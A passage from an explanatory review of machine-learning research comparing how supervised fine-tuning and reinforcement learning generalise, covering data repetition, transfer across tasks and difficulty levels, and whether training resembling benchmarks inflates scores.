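| Fresh-solution: 579 problems, a new solution at each visit | 58.1 | 38.7 |
| Once-trained: 4,480 problems, one solution each | 66.3 | 50.8 |

Here repetition did most of its harm while the model was learning. Replacing repeated solutions with new ones added 20.2 points. Having more problems added another 8.2, so the small number of problems was also harmful in itself.

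The later stage lowered all three models' scores, and the drilled model lost no more points than the others. After the harsher instruction stage, every model scored below 1%. New solutions protected reasoning the base model could already do, but on this task they helped the model learn without helping it retain what it had learned. This is one artificial task, so the result doesn't show which other skills new solutions would protect.

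### How strong the fragility evidence is

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* is a preprint by a single author, Sheikh, and other groups have not had much time to check it. Before each experiment, Sheikh registered predictions and the numbers that would count as success. Of 70 predictions, 50 held, 17 failed at least in part, and 3 could not be judged. Twelve of the failures concerned the arithmetic task, an exploratory line of work that began before the main experiments. The predictions about the basic comparison between drilled, once-trained and fresh-solution models held.

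The failed predictions cast more doubt on the explanation than on the effect itself. For example, Sheikh expected later training to move the drilled model further from the base model's way of reasoning. The model instead moved slightly closer, but it still became worse at solving problems.

The effect had the same direction across two further runs with new problems, a 35-billion-weight model from the same family and a model from another developer, but its size varied. In the harsher instruction stage, the drilled 9-billion-weight model lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than the once-trained one, depending on which solutions it had repeated. In the milder stage of 60 updates, the range was 13.1 to 17.8. The 86.0% figure after one epoch comes from a single set of repeated solutions, so it is a poor guide to what another developer would see.

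### Why the two fine-tuning results can both be right

Kopiczko and colleagues measured models when their reasoning training ended, while Sheikh measured them after further training on something else. Before that further training, repetition seemed harmless in Sheikh's experiment too, since the drilled model scored 95.4% and the once-trained one 94.6%. Kopiczko and colleagues' forgetting test compared models only before and after the reasoning training, so their results don't show whether another stage of training would reveal a weakness.

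The models also had different amounts to gain from repetition. After a single pass over 51,200 examples, Olmo3-7B still failed to finish most of its answers, and more repetition corrected this. Sheikh's base model already reasoned well once its reasoning section was open. A single pass over 4,480 of its own solutions taught it to reason without that help and raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 94.1%, which left little for repetition to improve. One pass may have been enough because a model probably learns more easily from solutions in its own style than from another model's.

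It is still too early to conclude that every model with a repetition advantage will lose it. The two studies used different models, data and batch sizes, and neither followed the same models through the whole sequence. Sheikh cites an experiment by Kang and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to doing this. In that experiment, more epochs of reasoning fine-tuning could produce a model that was better at first but worse after later RL on the same skill.

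For a model that will receive no further training, the evidence favours repeating a small set of good solutions over spending the same number of steps on a single pass through a larger set, at least until the model has memorised the small set. If further training is planned, a score taken before it can be misleading, so the developer needs to test the model again afterwards.

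## How far learning carries under imitation and under reinforcement learning

In ordinary SFT, as with Sheikh's drilled model, each problem comes with one fixed answer. In RL, the model writes new answers each time it returns to a problem, which is closer to the fresh-solution control. SFT and RL therefore differ in both the objective and the answers the model trains on, and most comparisons change both at once.

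### A card game with a changed rule

In the best-known comparison, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts pictures as well as text, on two tasks and then changed the rules of those tasks.

In the first task, the model receives four playing cards and must combine their values to make 24, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt states this. With a jack, a 7, a 4 and a 3, the old rule allows 10 + 7 + 4 + 3 = 24. Under the new rule that sum is 25, so the model needs a different answer, such as (11 − 3) × (7 − 4).

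In the second task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It answers with compass directions such as "northeast" during training, and with turns such as "slightly right" in the test.

All the main runs started from a copy of the model that had already had some SFT. The team then continued with SFT or switched to RL, using equal amounts of computation. In the RL runs, a program called a verifier checked each answer and added the result to the prompt so the model could try again. The team also tested visual changes, such as cards of a different colour.

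| Task | Change in the test | Before (%) | After RL (%) | After more SFT (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cards as text | Face cards count 11–13 | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as pictures | Face cards count 11–13 | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation by text | Turns replace compass directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation by pictures | Turns replace compass directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as pictures | Red suits replace black ones | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
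| Navigation by pictures | Other cities replace New York | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The results move in the same direction in every row, but by very different amounts. When the card values changed, RL added only three or four percentage points, and the model still failed on about 85% of hands. The largest fall was in navigation, from 80.8% to 1.3%. A model would score that badly if it could no longer follow directions, but also if it understood them perfectly and kept answering in compass directions.

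The verifier contributed a good deal to RL's success. In the text version of the card game, RL with ten rounds of checking improved the out-of-distribution score by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 points for a single round with the same computation. RL also depended on the SFT that came before it. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model rambled and the verifier could not extract an answer to reward. RL also failed after too much SFT, because the model kept applying the training rule and RL could not restore its performance under the new one.

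SFT also made the model worse at recognising the cards in the pictures, and ten further runs with different settings did not solve the problem. The team suspects the loss is the cause, because it is summed over all the tokens in an answer, and far more of them belong to the arithmetic than to the names of the cards. In RL the score depends on the whole answer, and a single misread card usually makes that answer wrong.

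### What a fixed prompt leaves undecided

Chu and colleagues use "memorisation" to mean producing near-exact copies of training examples. A model that counts every king as 10 in a hand that wasn't in its training data has instead learned a rule that is too narrow.

The training prompts always stated that face cards count as 10, so a model could ignore the statement and treat the value as a constant without doing any worse in training. This is the stars-and-moons problem again. Mixing the two card rules in training would remove it, because about two-thirds of random four-card hands contain a face card, and on those a model that ignored the prompt would often give a wrong sum.

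*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that varying the instructions during training removes much of the failure. SFT models trained with one fixed instruction text hold on to the meaning the instructions had in training, while models trained with varied instructions adapt much better to new ones. Part of what looked like a limit of SFT was therefore due to a narrow set of training prompts.

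A likely reason RL did better is that the starting model's answers already depended somewhat on the stated rule, and RL disrupted this dependence less. Fixed prompts don't explain the difference, since the RL runs had the same fixed rule and their reward didn't favour reading it either.

The length of SFT also matters. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals the OOD Forgetting in SFT*, found that out-of-distribution performance rises early in SFT, peaks and then declines, and that subsequent RL recovers much of what the model lost. A comparison that uses only the end of a long SFT run measures the model after this decline. Stopping at the peak would help, but a developer can't detect it from a held-out score on the training distribution alone.

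### Training on mathematics and keeping other abilities

Changing a card's value tests transfer to a task close to the training task. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how training a model only on mathematics affects quite different abilities. They first tested more than 20 published reasoning models. Models trained with RL usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained with SFT often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation.

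Published models differ in many ways, so the team ran its own comparison on Qwen3-14B-Base with one set of mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, generated the solutions, and the team kept those with correct final answers. Qwen3-32B generated one set in its "thinking" mode, with long chains of thought, and another with that mode off. For RL, the reward depended only on the final answer.

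The team also measured how much training changed each model's internal activations. They ran the same inputs through each model before and after training and recorded the activations at every layer. They found the two directions in which the activations varied most and calculated how far the average activation had shifted along them. In the table, each score is the average of four tests, and the shifts are in arbitrary units.

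| Model | Maths score | Other reasoning score | Non-reasoning score | Shift on maths | Shift on other reasoning | Shift on non-reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 | – | – | – |
| SFT, with long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT, without long reasoning | 32.3 | 44.1 | 29.0 | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

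On other reasoning tasks, Huan and colleagues report average scores of 60.0 for RL and 45.2 for SFT without long reasoning, but the individual scores they list average 51.0 and 44.1.

SFT with long reasoning brought most of the gain in mathematics and also helped with other reasoning, but the average on non-reasoning tests fell to less than half of the base model's. RL improved all three averages and changed the model's word choices less. After RL, the tokens whose rank had changed most in mathematical answers were logical connectives such as "But" and "So", whereas SFT also shifted many words unrelated to the task.

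These measurements support the idea that RL makes smaller changes, but they explain the damage less well. On non-reasoning tasks, the model with long-reasoning SFT moved almost the same distance as the RL model (38.2 against 36.9), yet it scored 21.1 and the RL model scored 53.2. The damage must also depend on the direction of the movement, or on something else that an average position does not capture.

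Huan and colleagues' summary measure, the Transferability Index, also needs careful reading. It divides the average relative gain on other tests by the relative gain in mathematics and multiplies by 100. On reasoning tests outside mathematics, SFT without long reasoning gets an index of 741.5 and RL gets 79.6, although RL's scores are higher on average. One reason is that the index divides by this SFT model's small gain in mathematics. Another is a planning test on which the base model scored 10.7 and every trained model scored more than 65. Such a jump after training on mathematics may reflect learning to give answers in the expected form.

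The comparison covers one SFT recipe, and others can give different results. Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long solutions to mathematics problems can improve reasoning in other subjects. The size of the improvement depended on the length of training, the quality and structure of the data, and the base model's capability. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports that, for small models, SFT on a stronger model's answers can produce better reasoning than RL.

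### A graded scale of transfer

Tests that are simply "in" or "out" of distribution show whether learning transfers but not how far. *The Generalization Spectrum* uses five levels, each of which takes away something that the test shares with a training problem. The training set consists of 64 problems from programming competitions:

- **D0, exact recall:** the training problem itself, solved in Python as in training.
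- **D1, new programming language:** the same problem, solved in C++.
- **D2, new story:** a problem with the same solution and the same required input and output, described in a completely different setting.
- **D3, related problem:** a different problem from the same family of algorithms.
- **D4, unrelated problem:** a programming problem chosen without regard to the training problem.

In one training problem, the task is to determine whether a girl can cross a two-row maze whose cells turn into lava and back. The D2 version instead has a maintenance trolley on two parallel railway lines whose segments close and reopen. A language model wrote these new stories, and a second model wrote a program to solve each one from scratch. The researchers checked that each program passed the original problem's tests.

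Methods also differ in how well a model learns its training problems, and better learning alone tends to improve transfer. The researchers therefore saved each model at many points during training and compared versions with about equal scores on D0. They also calculated a normalised gain,

$$G_i = \frac{r_i - b_i}{1 - b_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the trained model's success rate at level $i$ and $b_i$ is the base model's. The denominator is the most that the model could have gained. After RL, for example, the model's D0 score rose from 0.26 to 0.71, which is $(0.71 - 0.26)/(1 - 0.26) = 61\%$ of the possible gain.

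The table shows the success rates of the base model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and of versions that had reached a recall of about 0.7.

| Model | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| SFT on reference solutions | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| RL | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The gains from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) carried over to a new programming language but not to a new story, where the model did no better than before training. On related and unrelated problems, it did slightly worse than before training. The gains from reinforcement learning (RL) also shrank as the tests became less like the training problems, but they remained positive throughout. In normalised terms, RL improved performance on related problems by 11%, while SFT reduced it by 8%.

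The researchers had a language model classify the failed answers by cause. On the original problems, SFT cut failures caused by choosing the wrong kind of algorithm from 116 to 62, and RL cut them to 44. On the problems retold with new stories, the base model had 177 such failures, the SFT model 172 and the RL model 125. The SFT model had learned which algorithm to use, but mostly for problems in their original wording.

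The base model could recognise a retold problem when the prompt included the matching training problem and its solution. With that help and no change to its weights, it solved 63% of the D2 problems. It solved only 17% of the related problems when given their paired examples, less than with no example. An example in the prompt helped when its solution could be carried over almost directly and lowered the solve rate otherwise.

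The SFT run in this comparison was also unusually repetitive. It used 64 reference solutions in batches of 64, so each step amounted to a full pass over the data. The model in the table came from step 1,900, so it had been trained on each solution about 1,900 times. Few developers would repeat data that much, and a more typical run might keep more of its far transfer.

RL's advantage is also less certain on D3 and D4, the problems furthest from training, than on D1 and D2. With 256 training problems instead of 64, RL still did better on D1 and D2, but the methods did about equally well on D3 and D4. The researchers report the same convergence for a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

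### Keeping the loss and changing the answers

In the comparisons so far, RL has differed from SFT in both its objective and the source of its answers. *The Generalization Spectrum* separates the two with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which uses the ordinary SFT loss but trains on the base model's own solutions, keeping only those that pass all the tests. The paper also tests SFT on solutions from another model, GPT-OSS-20B, and several ways of adding guidance. The next table compares all of these methods at a recall of about 0.6.

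| Training | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT on GPT-OSS solutions | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| SFT on reference solutions | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions (RFT) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| RL | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| RL with the key idea as a hint | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Self-distillation | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

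Reinforcement learning (RL) led supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reference solutions by 14 points on related problems and 13 on unrelated ones. Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions instead (RFT) narrowed those gaps by ten and nine points. At a recall of 0.7, RFT came within a point of RL on both. On these more distant problems, then, most of RL's advantage came from the source of the answers. In a new programming language, however, RFT did no better than ordinary SFT, and RL led both by at least 13 points. Each level had only 64 problems, so a difference of three or four points could be chance, but RL's lead in the new language is larger than that.

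The more natural the answers were to the base model, the better SFT transferred. Perplexity measures this as, roughly, the number of equally likely tokens the model would be choosing between at each position. It was 1.30 for the model's own solutions, 2.51 for the reference solutions and 4.29 for those by GPT-OSS. Imitating unfamiliar Python solutions also seems to have worsened the model's C++. Across training, 17.6% of the SFT model's C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 6.8% for RFT and 5.5% for RL. But RFT avoided most of these errors without improving its D1 score, so compile errors cannot be the main reason for RL's lead on D1.

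The solution to the RL objective given earlier shows why the source can matter more than the objective. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the penalty $\beta$ for leaving the starting model is very small, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\approx\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, r(x,y')}.$$

Ideal RL removes the starting model's wrong answers and scales up the rest in proportion. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 40% of its attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the other half. After ideal RL, it uses A 80% of the time and B 20%. SFT on a very large sample of the model's own correct answers would ideally give the same result, because 80% of those answers use A and 20% use B. SFT on answers from a teacher that always uses A removes B altogether.

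Real training never reaches this ideal, and the formula covers only the training problems. Two models that agree on all of these problems can still behave differently on others.

The last two rows of the table show that neither RL nor training on self-written answers guarantees far transfer. In hinted RL, the prompt named the key idea for solving each problem. The model reached a recall of 0.6 after 60 steps instead of 170, but it did worse on related and unrelated problems than it did with ordinary RL. Ordinary RL may have transferred better because the model had to find the idea itself. In self-distillation, the model also writes its own answers, but training pushes them towards what it would have written if it had seen the reference solution. This helped with new languages and stories but left the model well below its starting level on D3 and D4.

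### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

RL usually gives the model more answers to learn from than imitation does, and those answers are more familiar to the model. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and measured transfer as the average score on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning, including science, planning and understanding Chinese. RL raised this average from 33.8 to 43.8.

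In the usual comparison, SFT gets one correct answer per problem, whereas the RL run here generated eight rollouts per problem. The team built larger SFT sets, first using 39,623 correct examples to match the number of correct rollouts from the RL run. They then added 98,641 wrong examples to match the total number of rollouts, about 138,000. Some answers came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and some from the model that RL had produced.

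| Source of the SFT answers | One correct answer per problem | As many rollouts as RL |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

In mathematics, every model trained on single answers came close to RL or slightly exceeded it, so the differences would not have shown up in a mathematics test. SFT on the full number of rollouts from the RL-trained model transferred as well as RL. Hou and colleagues conclude that the best mixture does even better (44.4 against 43.8), but each score has a standard error of about 0.4, and they trained only one model for each condition. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture again scored about the same as RL, at 42.6 against 42.5.

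A large number of answers was not enough by itself. SFT on 138,000 rollouts from Qwen3-14B alone gained less than three points over the base model. Adding a little variety to the RL-trained model's answers could help. With one answer per problem, the best mixture took 30% of its answers from Qwen3-14B and scored 40.1.

Part of the gap between RL and SFT probably comes from the format of the answers. Four of the twelve tests account for nearly nine-tenths of RL's gain. One of them, MMLU-Pro, offers up to ten options per question, so guessing should give about 10%. The base model scored 9.2%, and SFT on single answers from Qwen3-14B lowered this to 1.1%. A model that scores so far below chance is most likely failing to give its choice in a format the test can score, and it may know as much as before.

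#### Distinct answers and rare methods

Larger data sets also mean more training, so the team trained on smaller sets of rollouts for more epochs, keeping the computation about the same. Transfer got worse as the number of distinct rollouts fell. Kopiczko and colleagues found the opposite when they repeated a small set of solutions. However, their models gained largely by learning to finish their answers, and many of their test problems were in mathematics, which the training covered. For transfer to other subjects, adding distinct answers seems to help more than repeating the same ones.

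Hou and colleagues think the benefit comes from rare solution methods. They used a language model to label the methods in each training answer and found 138, including the pigeonhole principle, proof by contradiction and dynamic programming. A few methods were very common, and many were rare. Training sets with more rollouts per problem contained more of the rare methods often enough to count, and models trained on them used rare methods more often in other subjects.

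To test whether the training data caused this, the team trained a model only on answers whose methods were among the most common 80%. On MMLU-Pro, this model used the rare methods in 455 answers, of which 40 were correct. A model trained on unrestricted data used them in 550 answers, of which 108 were correct. This shows that leaving rare methods out of the training data makes a model use them less often and less successfully. It is weaker evidence that the rare methods account for the improvement in the average score, because the team did not report the restricted model's overall results, and a language model assigned all the labels.

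They also proved a version of the argument for a very small transformer. Each question has $K$ correct answers, each standing for a different method. One method is common in the SFT data and the others are rare. On the test, only one method works for each prompt. RL learns all the methods equally well and passes. SFT passes if each tested method made up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers, but is right at most half the time if each made up no more than $1/K$.

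In the proof, the model starts with no preference between methods, which helps RL a good deal. Every correct answer earns the same reward, so the methods stay equally common. A pre-trained model has preferences, and in the earlier example ideal RL kept method A four times as common as method B. RL can preserve the rare methods a model already uses, but the proof doesn't show that it would make them more common.

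### What is left for the objective

Matching the answers removes most of RL's lead in far transfer, which leaves less for the objective itself to explain. One thing the objective does is select problems. In GRPO, the form of RL that Hou and colleagues used, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training weights answer $i$ by

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

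If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every answer has the average reward, so the problem contributes nothing. RL therefore concentrates on problems that are moderately hard for the model at that point in training, and *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* attributes part of RL's advantage to this. Filtering SFT data can have a similar effect, and the paper proposes it as a way to narrow the gap between SFT and RL. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, restricting SFT to about 10,000 problems that the RL run had solved at least once improved transfer, even though the model had fewer examples.

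The RL objective also makes wrong answers less likely, which SFT can't do, but this may matter little for far transfer. When Hou and colleagues added the 98,641 wrong rollouts to the training data, SFT trained the model to imitate them, the reverse of what RL does, and transfer improved. They suggest that many of these answers contain sound steps before the mistake.

The training objective may matter more for near transfer. RL still outperformed SFT in a new programming language when SFT used the model's own correct solutions (RFT). But even this comparison does not hold the variety of answers fixed, because the RFT model trained on solutions written by the base model, while the RL model kept writing new answers as it improved. Settling the point would require repeating the graded test with as many distinct answers for SFT as for RL.

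Even when SFT matched RL, it still depended on RL. The answers that transferred best in Hou and colleagues' experiments came mostly from a model that had already been trained with RL on the same problems.

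## Reinforcement learning on a narrow set of tasks

RL often generalises further than imitation, but someone still has to choose which tasks to reward. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever suggested that this choice might explain why models did very well on difficult tests while their economic effect, in his view, lagged far behind. Models also made elementary mistakes. In his example, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first.

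Sutskever said that pre-training requires little selection of data because developers want all of it. For RL, they have to build environments, which are sets of tasks with a way of scoring attempts. He had heard that every company has teams doing this. He thought that people inadvertently "take inspiration from the evals", the tests on which companies report results, because they want good scores at release and look for training that would help.

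Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate variations.

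A good contest result after 100 hours of practice is better evidence of general ability than the same result after 10,000, because practice can explain less of it. This is true even if the extra practice does no harm. The comparison doesn't explain where general ability comes from. When Patel asked what the student who practised for 100 hours had beforehand, Sutskever could only answer that some people have "it".

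His explanation requires that developers' RL tasks resemble the tests and that what a model learns from those tasks carries over poorly to other work. If it carried over well, training for the tests would be a good way to make a model useful. Outsiders can rarely check the first claim, because it concerns decisions made inside companies, but researchers can examine the second with experiments.

### How many game levels an agent needs

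Researchers had this problem with RL before they applied it to language models. They often trained and tested agents on the same video games, so a high score could come from skill or from a memorised route. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to distinguish the two. The player runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin, and a program can generate almost unlimited levels.

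The team trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on a new level every time, about two million in total. All trained for 256 million time steps, so only the number of distinct levels differed. An agent with 100 levels must have played each one thousands of times.

Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels from the same generator than on their training levels. The gap was still noticeable at 16,000 training levels, and the agent that never saw a level twice did best on new levels. Making the agents' actions more random during training helped more than the standard methods for limiting overfitting.

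*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to a collection of 16 games called Procgen. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they performed as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Larger networks performed better on new levels.

In another Procgen experiment, the levels always came in the same order, and the agent went back to the first level whenever it failed. Most agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the team shuffled the order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the games in general.

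These agents started with no knowledge. A language model starts RL after training on an enormous amount of text, so it may need far fewer examples. On the other hand, the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels and kept the same rules. Thousands of levels were enough to learn one game, but the experiments didn't test whether an agent could then play another.

### More rules and larger grids

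After hearing Sutskever's argument, Patel raised two possible remedies, which were to add more kinds of environment or to look for a way of training that carries over from a few environments to many tasks. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the first remedy. Because the study used SFT instead of RL, its results show what wider training data can do but don't measure the effect of a reward.

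The tasks were puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, one rule joins separate horizontal bars into a single stack. A generator can produce many puzzles for each rule, with different colours, positions and sizes.

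The team trained three small models on 60 to 193 rules, with 50 puzzles for each rule. Every training set included the same 50 rules, and the team always tested on new puzzles from those rules. Accuracy rose from 39.3% to 51.6% for Qwen3-1.7B. It rose from 39.1% to 45.0% for a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, and from 7.5% to 13.0% for T5Gemma, which reads the whole input before it writes.

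Practice on other rules therefore seems to have helped with familiar ones. But the larger set also contained more than three times as many puzzles, so part of the gain may come from additional training. Qwen3-1.7B improved clearly on only 19 of the 50 rules. The test also doesn't show whether training on more rules helps with a rule absent from the training data.

A second experiment kept the rules and changed the size of the grids. Small grids measured at most 15 by 15 squares.

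| Model | Trained on small: small test (%) | Trained on small: large test (%) | Trained on large: small test (%) | Trained on large: large test (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5 | 24.3 | 51.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen mixture-of-experts | 53.1 | 12.7 | 36.4 | 42.4 |
| T5Gemma | 64.4 | 5.9 | 45.0 | 33.9 |

Every model trained on small grids lost at least 40 percentage points on large ones. Training on large grids carried over much better to small ones, and T5Gemma did better on the small grids than on the large ones it had trained on. Nishat and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the whole grid is right, so a model that has learned the rule may still fail on a large grid because it makes a mistake while writing out hundreds of squares.

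On the original ARC evaluation puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B never scored above 3.5% during training, compared with 54.4% on new puzzles that used familiar rules. The original puzzles use different rules and are also harder, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the difference in rules.

### From mathematics and code to law and medicine

The question most relevant to Sutskever's argument is whether RL on tasks with checkable answers helps in subjects that are harder to check. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied this in two ways in *Breaking Barriers*. They first compared each of 18 released RL models with the model its developers had started from, using 16 tests of mathematics, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes law, finance and medicine.

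On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects covered by a model's RL training and fell by 3.19 points in other subjects, but results varied widely between models. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the subjects they were trained on. Three models lost more than 20 points in other subjects, while the remaining models gained about 1.3 points there on average.

The pattern differs between two versions of the same coding model, Absolute Zero Reasoner. The version with 7 billion weights gained 30.1 points in code and lost 23.3 elsewhere, while the 14-billion version gained 25.0 in code and 24.3 elsewhere. Hu and colleagues use the smaller model as evidence that the narrowness comes from RL itself, but the larger model's results are hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

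Some of the changes are probably due to the format of the answers. On PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe medical questions, the model Fino1-8B scored 3.26% before its RL training in finance and 1.28% afterwards. Both scores are far below chance, so most of the model's answers were probably in a format the test could not score.

In the second, more controlled part of the study, the team trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights, each on 40,000 problems from a single subject area, using the same RL method and settings.

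| RL training | Mathematics tests | Code tests | Knowledge-intensive tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Improved | Improved | Got worse |
| Code | Less consistent transfer | Improved | Got worse |
| Knowledge-intensive problems | Improved | No noticeable decline | Got worse |

The model trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points on mathematics tests and lost 1.8 points across all other tests. None of the three models improved significantly across the tests outside its own area. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar subjects widened during training and levelled off after about one epoch.

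Mathematics and code are similar because both require exact steps towards an answer that a program can check. The team describes law, finance and medicine as less structured because they require judgment and knowledge that differ from case to case. That would explain why the model trained on knowledge-intensive problems got worse even in its own area, which covers quite different subjects.

The result varies by base model. Repeating the mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct raised accuracy by 6.5 points on mathematics and by a small but statistically significant 1.4 points elsewhere. RL on mathematics therefore doesn't have to damage other subjects, but in both cases most of the benefit was on tasks similar to the training tasks. These are small models, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when a company trains a much larger one on hundreds of environments.

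### Transfer between generated puzzles

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) found much larger gains across subjects. Their library contains more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RL on one category of problems at a time and tested it on other categories. The table shows accuracy for the combinations of training and test categories they report.

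| Test | Before RL (%) | After RL on algebra (%) | After RL on algorithms (%) | After RL on logic (%) | After RL on games (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |
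| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| ARC-style puzzles | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |

Training on algorithms more than doubled accuracy in algebra, and even training on games, which the model played badly, nearly doubled it. In Sutskever's terms, practice for one contest helped with others. The exceptions were games and ARC-style puzzles, where scores hardly changed or fell slightly.

However, all these problems come from the same library and have short answers that a program can check. The reward also included a bonus for using the required answer format, and Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the rapid early rise in reward to learning this format. The geometry score started at only 0.8%, so learning the format could have raised it considerably. The experiment agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that gains transfer between structured subjects, but it doesn't test law or medicine.

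The team also trained two models on the library's mathematics problems and tested them on MATH, a set of competition problems. Qwen's score rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Llama's rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, an easier set of school problems, both gained half a point, which is less than the margin of error.

### Training on the test itself

A company that trains for a test would normally avoid using the test problems themselves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much difference that restraint makes. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's official training problems and another on its test problems, then gave both the test. Their measure, the Oracle Performance Gap, is

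$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}},$$

where $P_{\text{test}}$ is the accuracy of the copy that trained on the test problems and $P_{\text{train}}$ that of the other copy. A large gap means that seeing the test gave a model a considerable advantage.

The next table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after RL on three sets of mathematics problems. DeepScaler is the team's own collection, taken mostly from competitions.

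| Benchmark | Before RL (%) | RL on a tenth of the training set (%) | RL on the full training set (%) | RL on the test set (%) | OPG (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH | 68.80 | 73.64 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 88.76 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16 |
| DeepScaler | 35.70 | 42.05 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66 |

With RL, training on the test set brought almost no advantage over training on the training set. The gap was also small with another RL method, with a Llama model, and on medicine and logic questions. The gap was much larger with SFT. On MATH, a model trained on written solutions to the training problems reached 42.0%, and one trained on the test answers reached 64.2%.

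Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer show whether an RL model generalises. But a model with a sound general grasp of the subject would also produce a gap near zero. The gap could also be small because RL can't reward a solution the model never finds, so even several passes over the test may teach the model little about particular problems. On MATH and DeepScaler, a tenth of the training data produced most of the gain, which suggests RL changed how the model worked on problems in general.

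#### Problems further from the training set

Chen and colleagues then ran stress tests to see how far the improvement extended. In the first, they divided mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each. The 7-billion-weight model trained on the hardest level solved 64% of the hardest problems, while the one trained on the easiest level solved 52%, the same as before training. All five models had similar average scores, so this difference would not have been visible from the averages alone.

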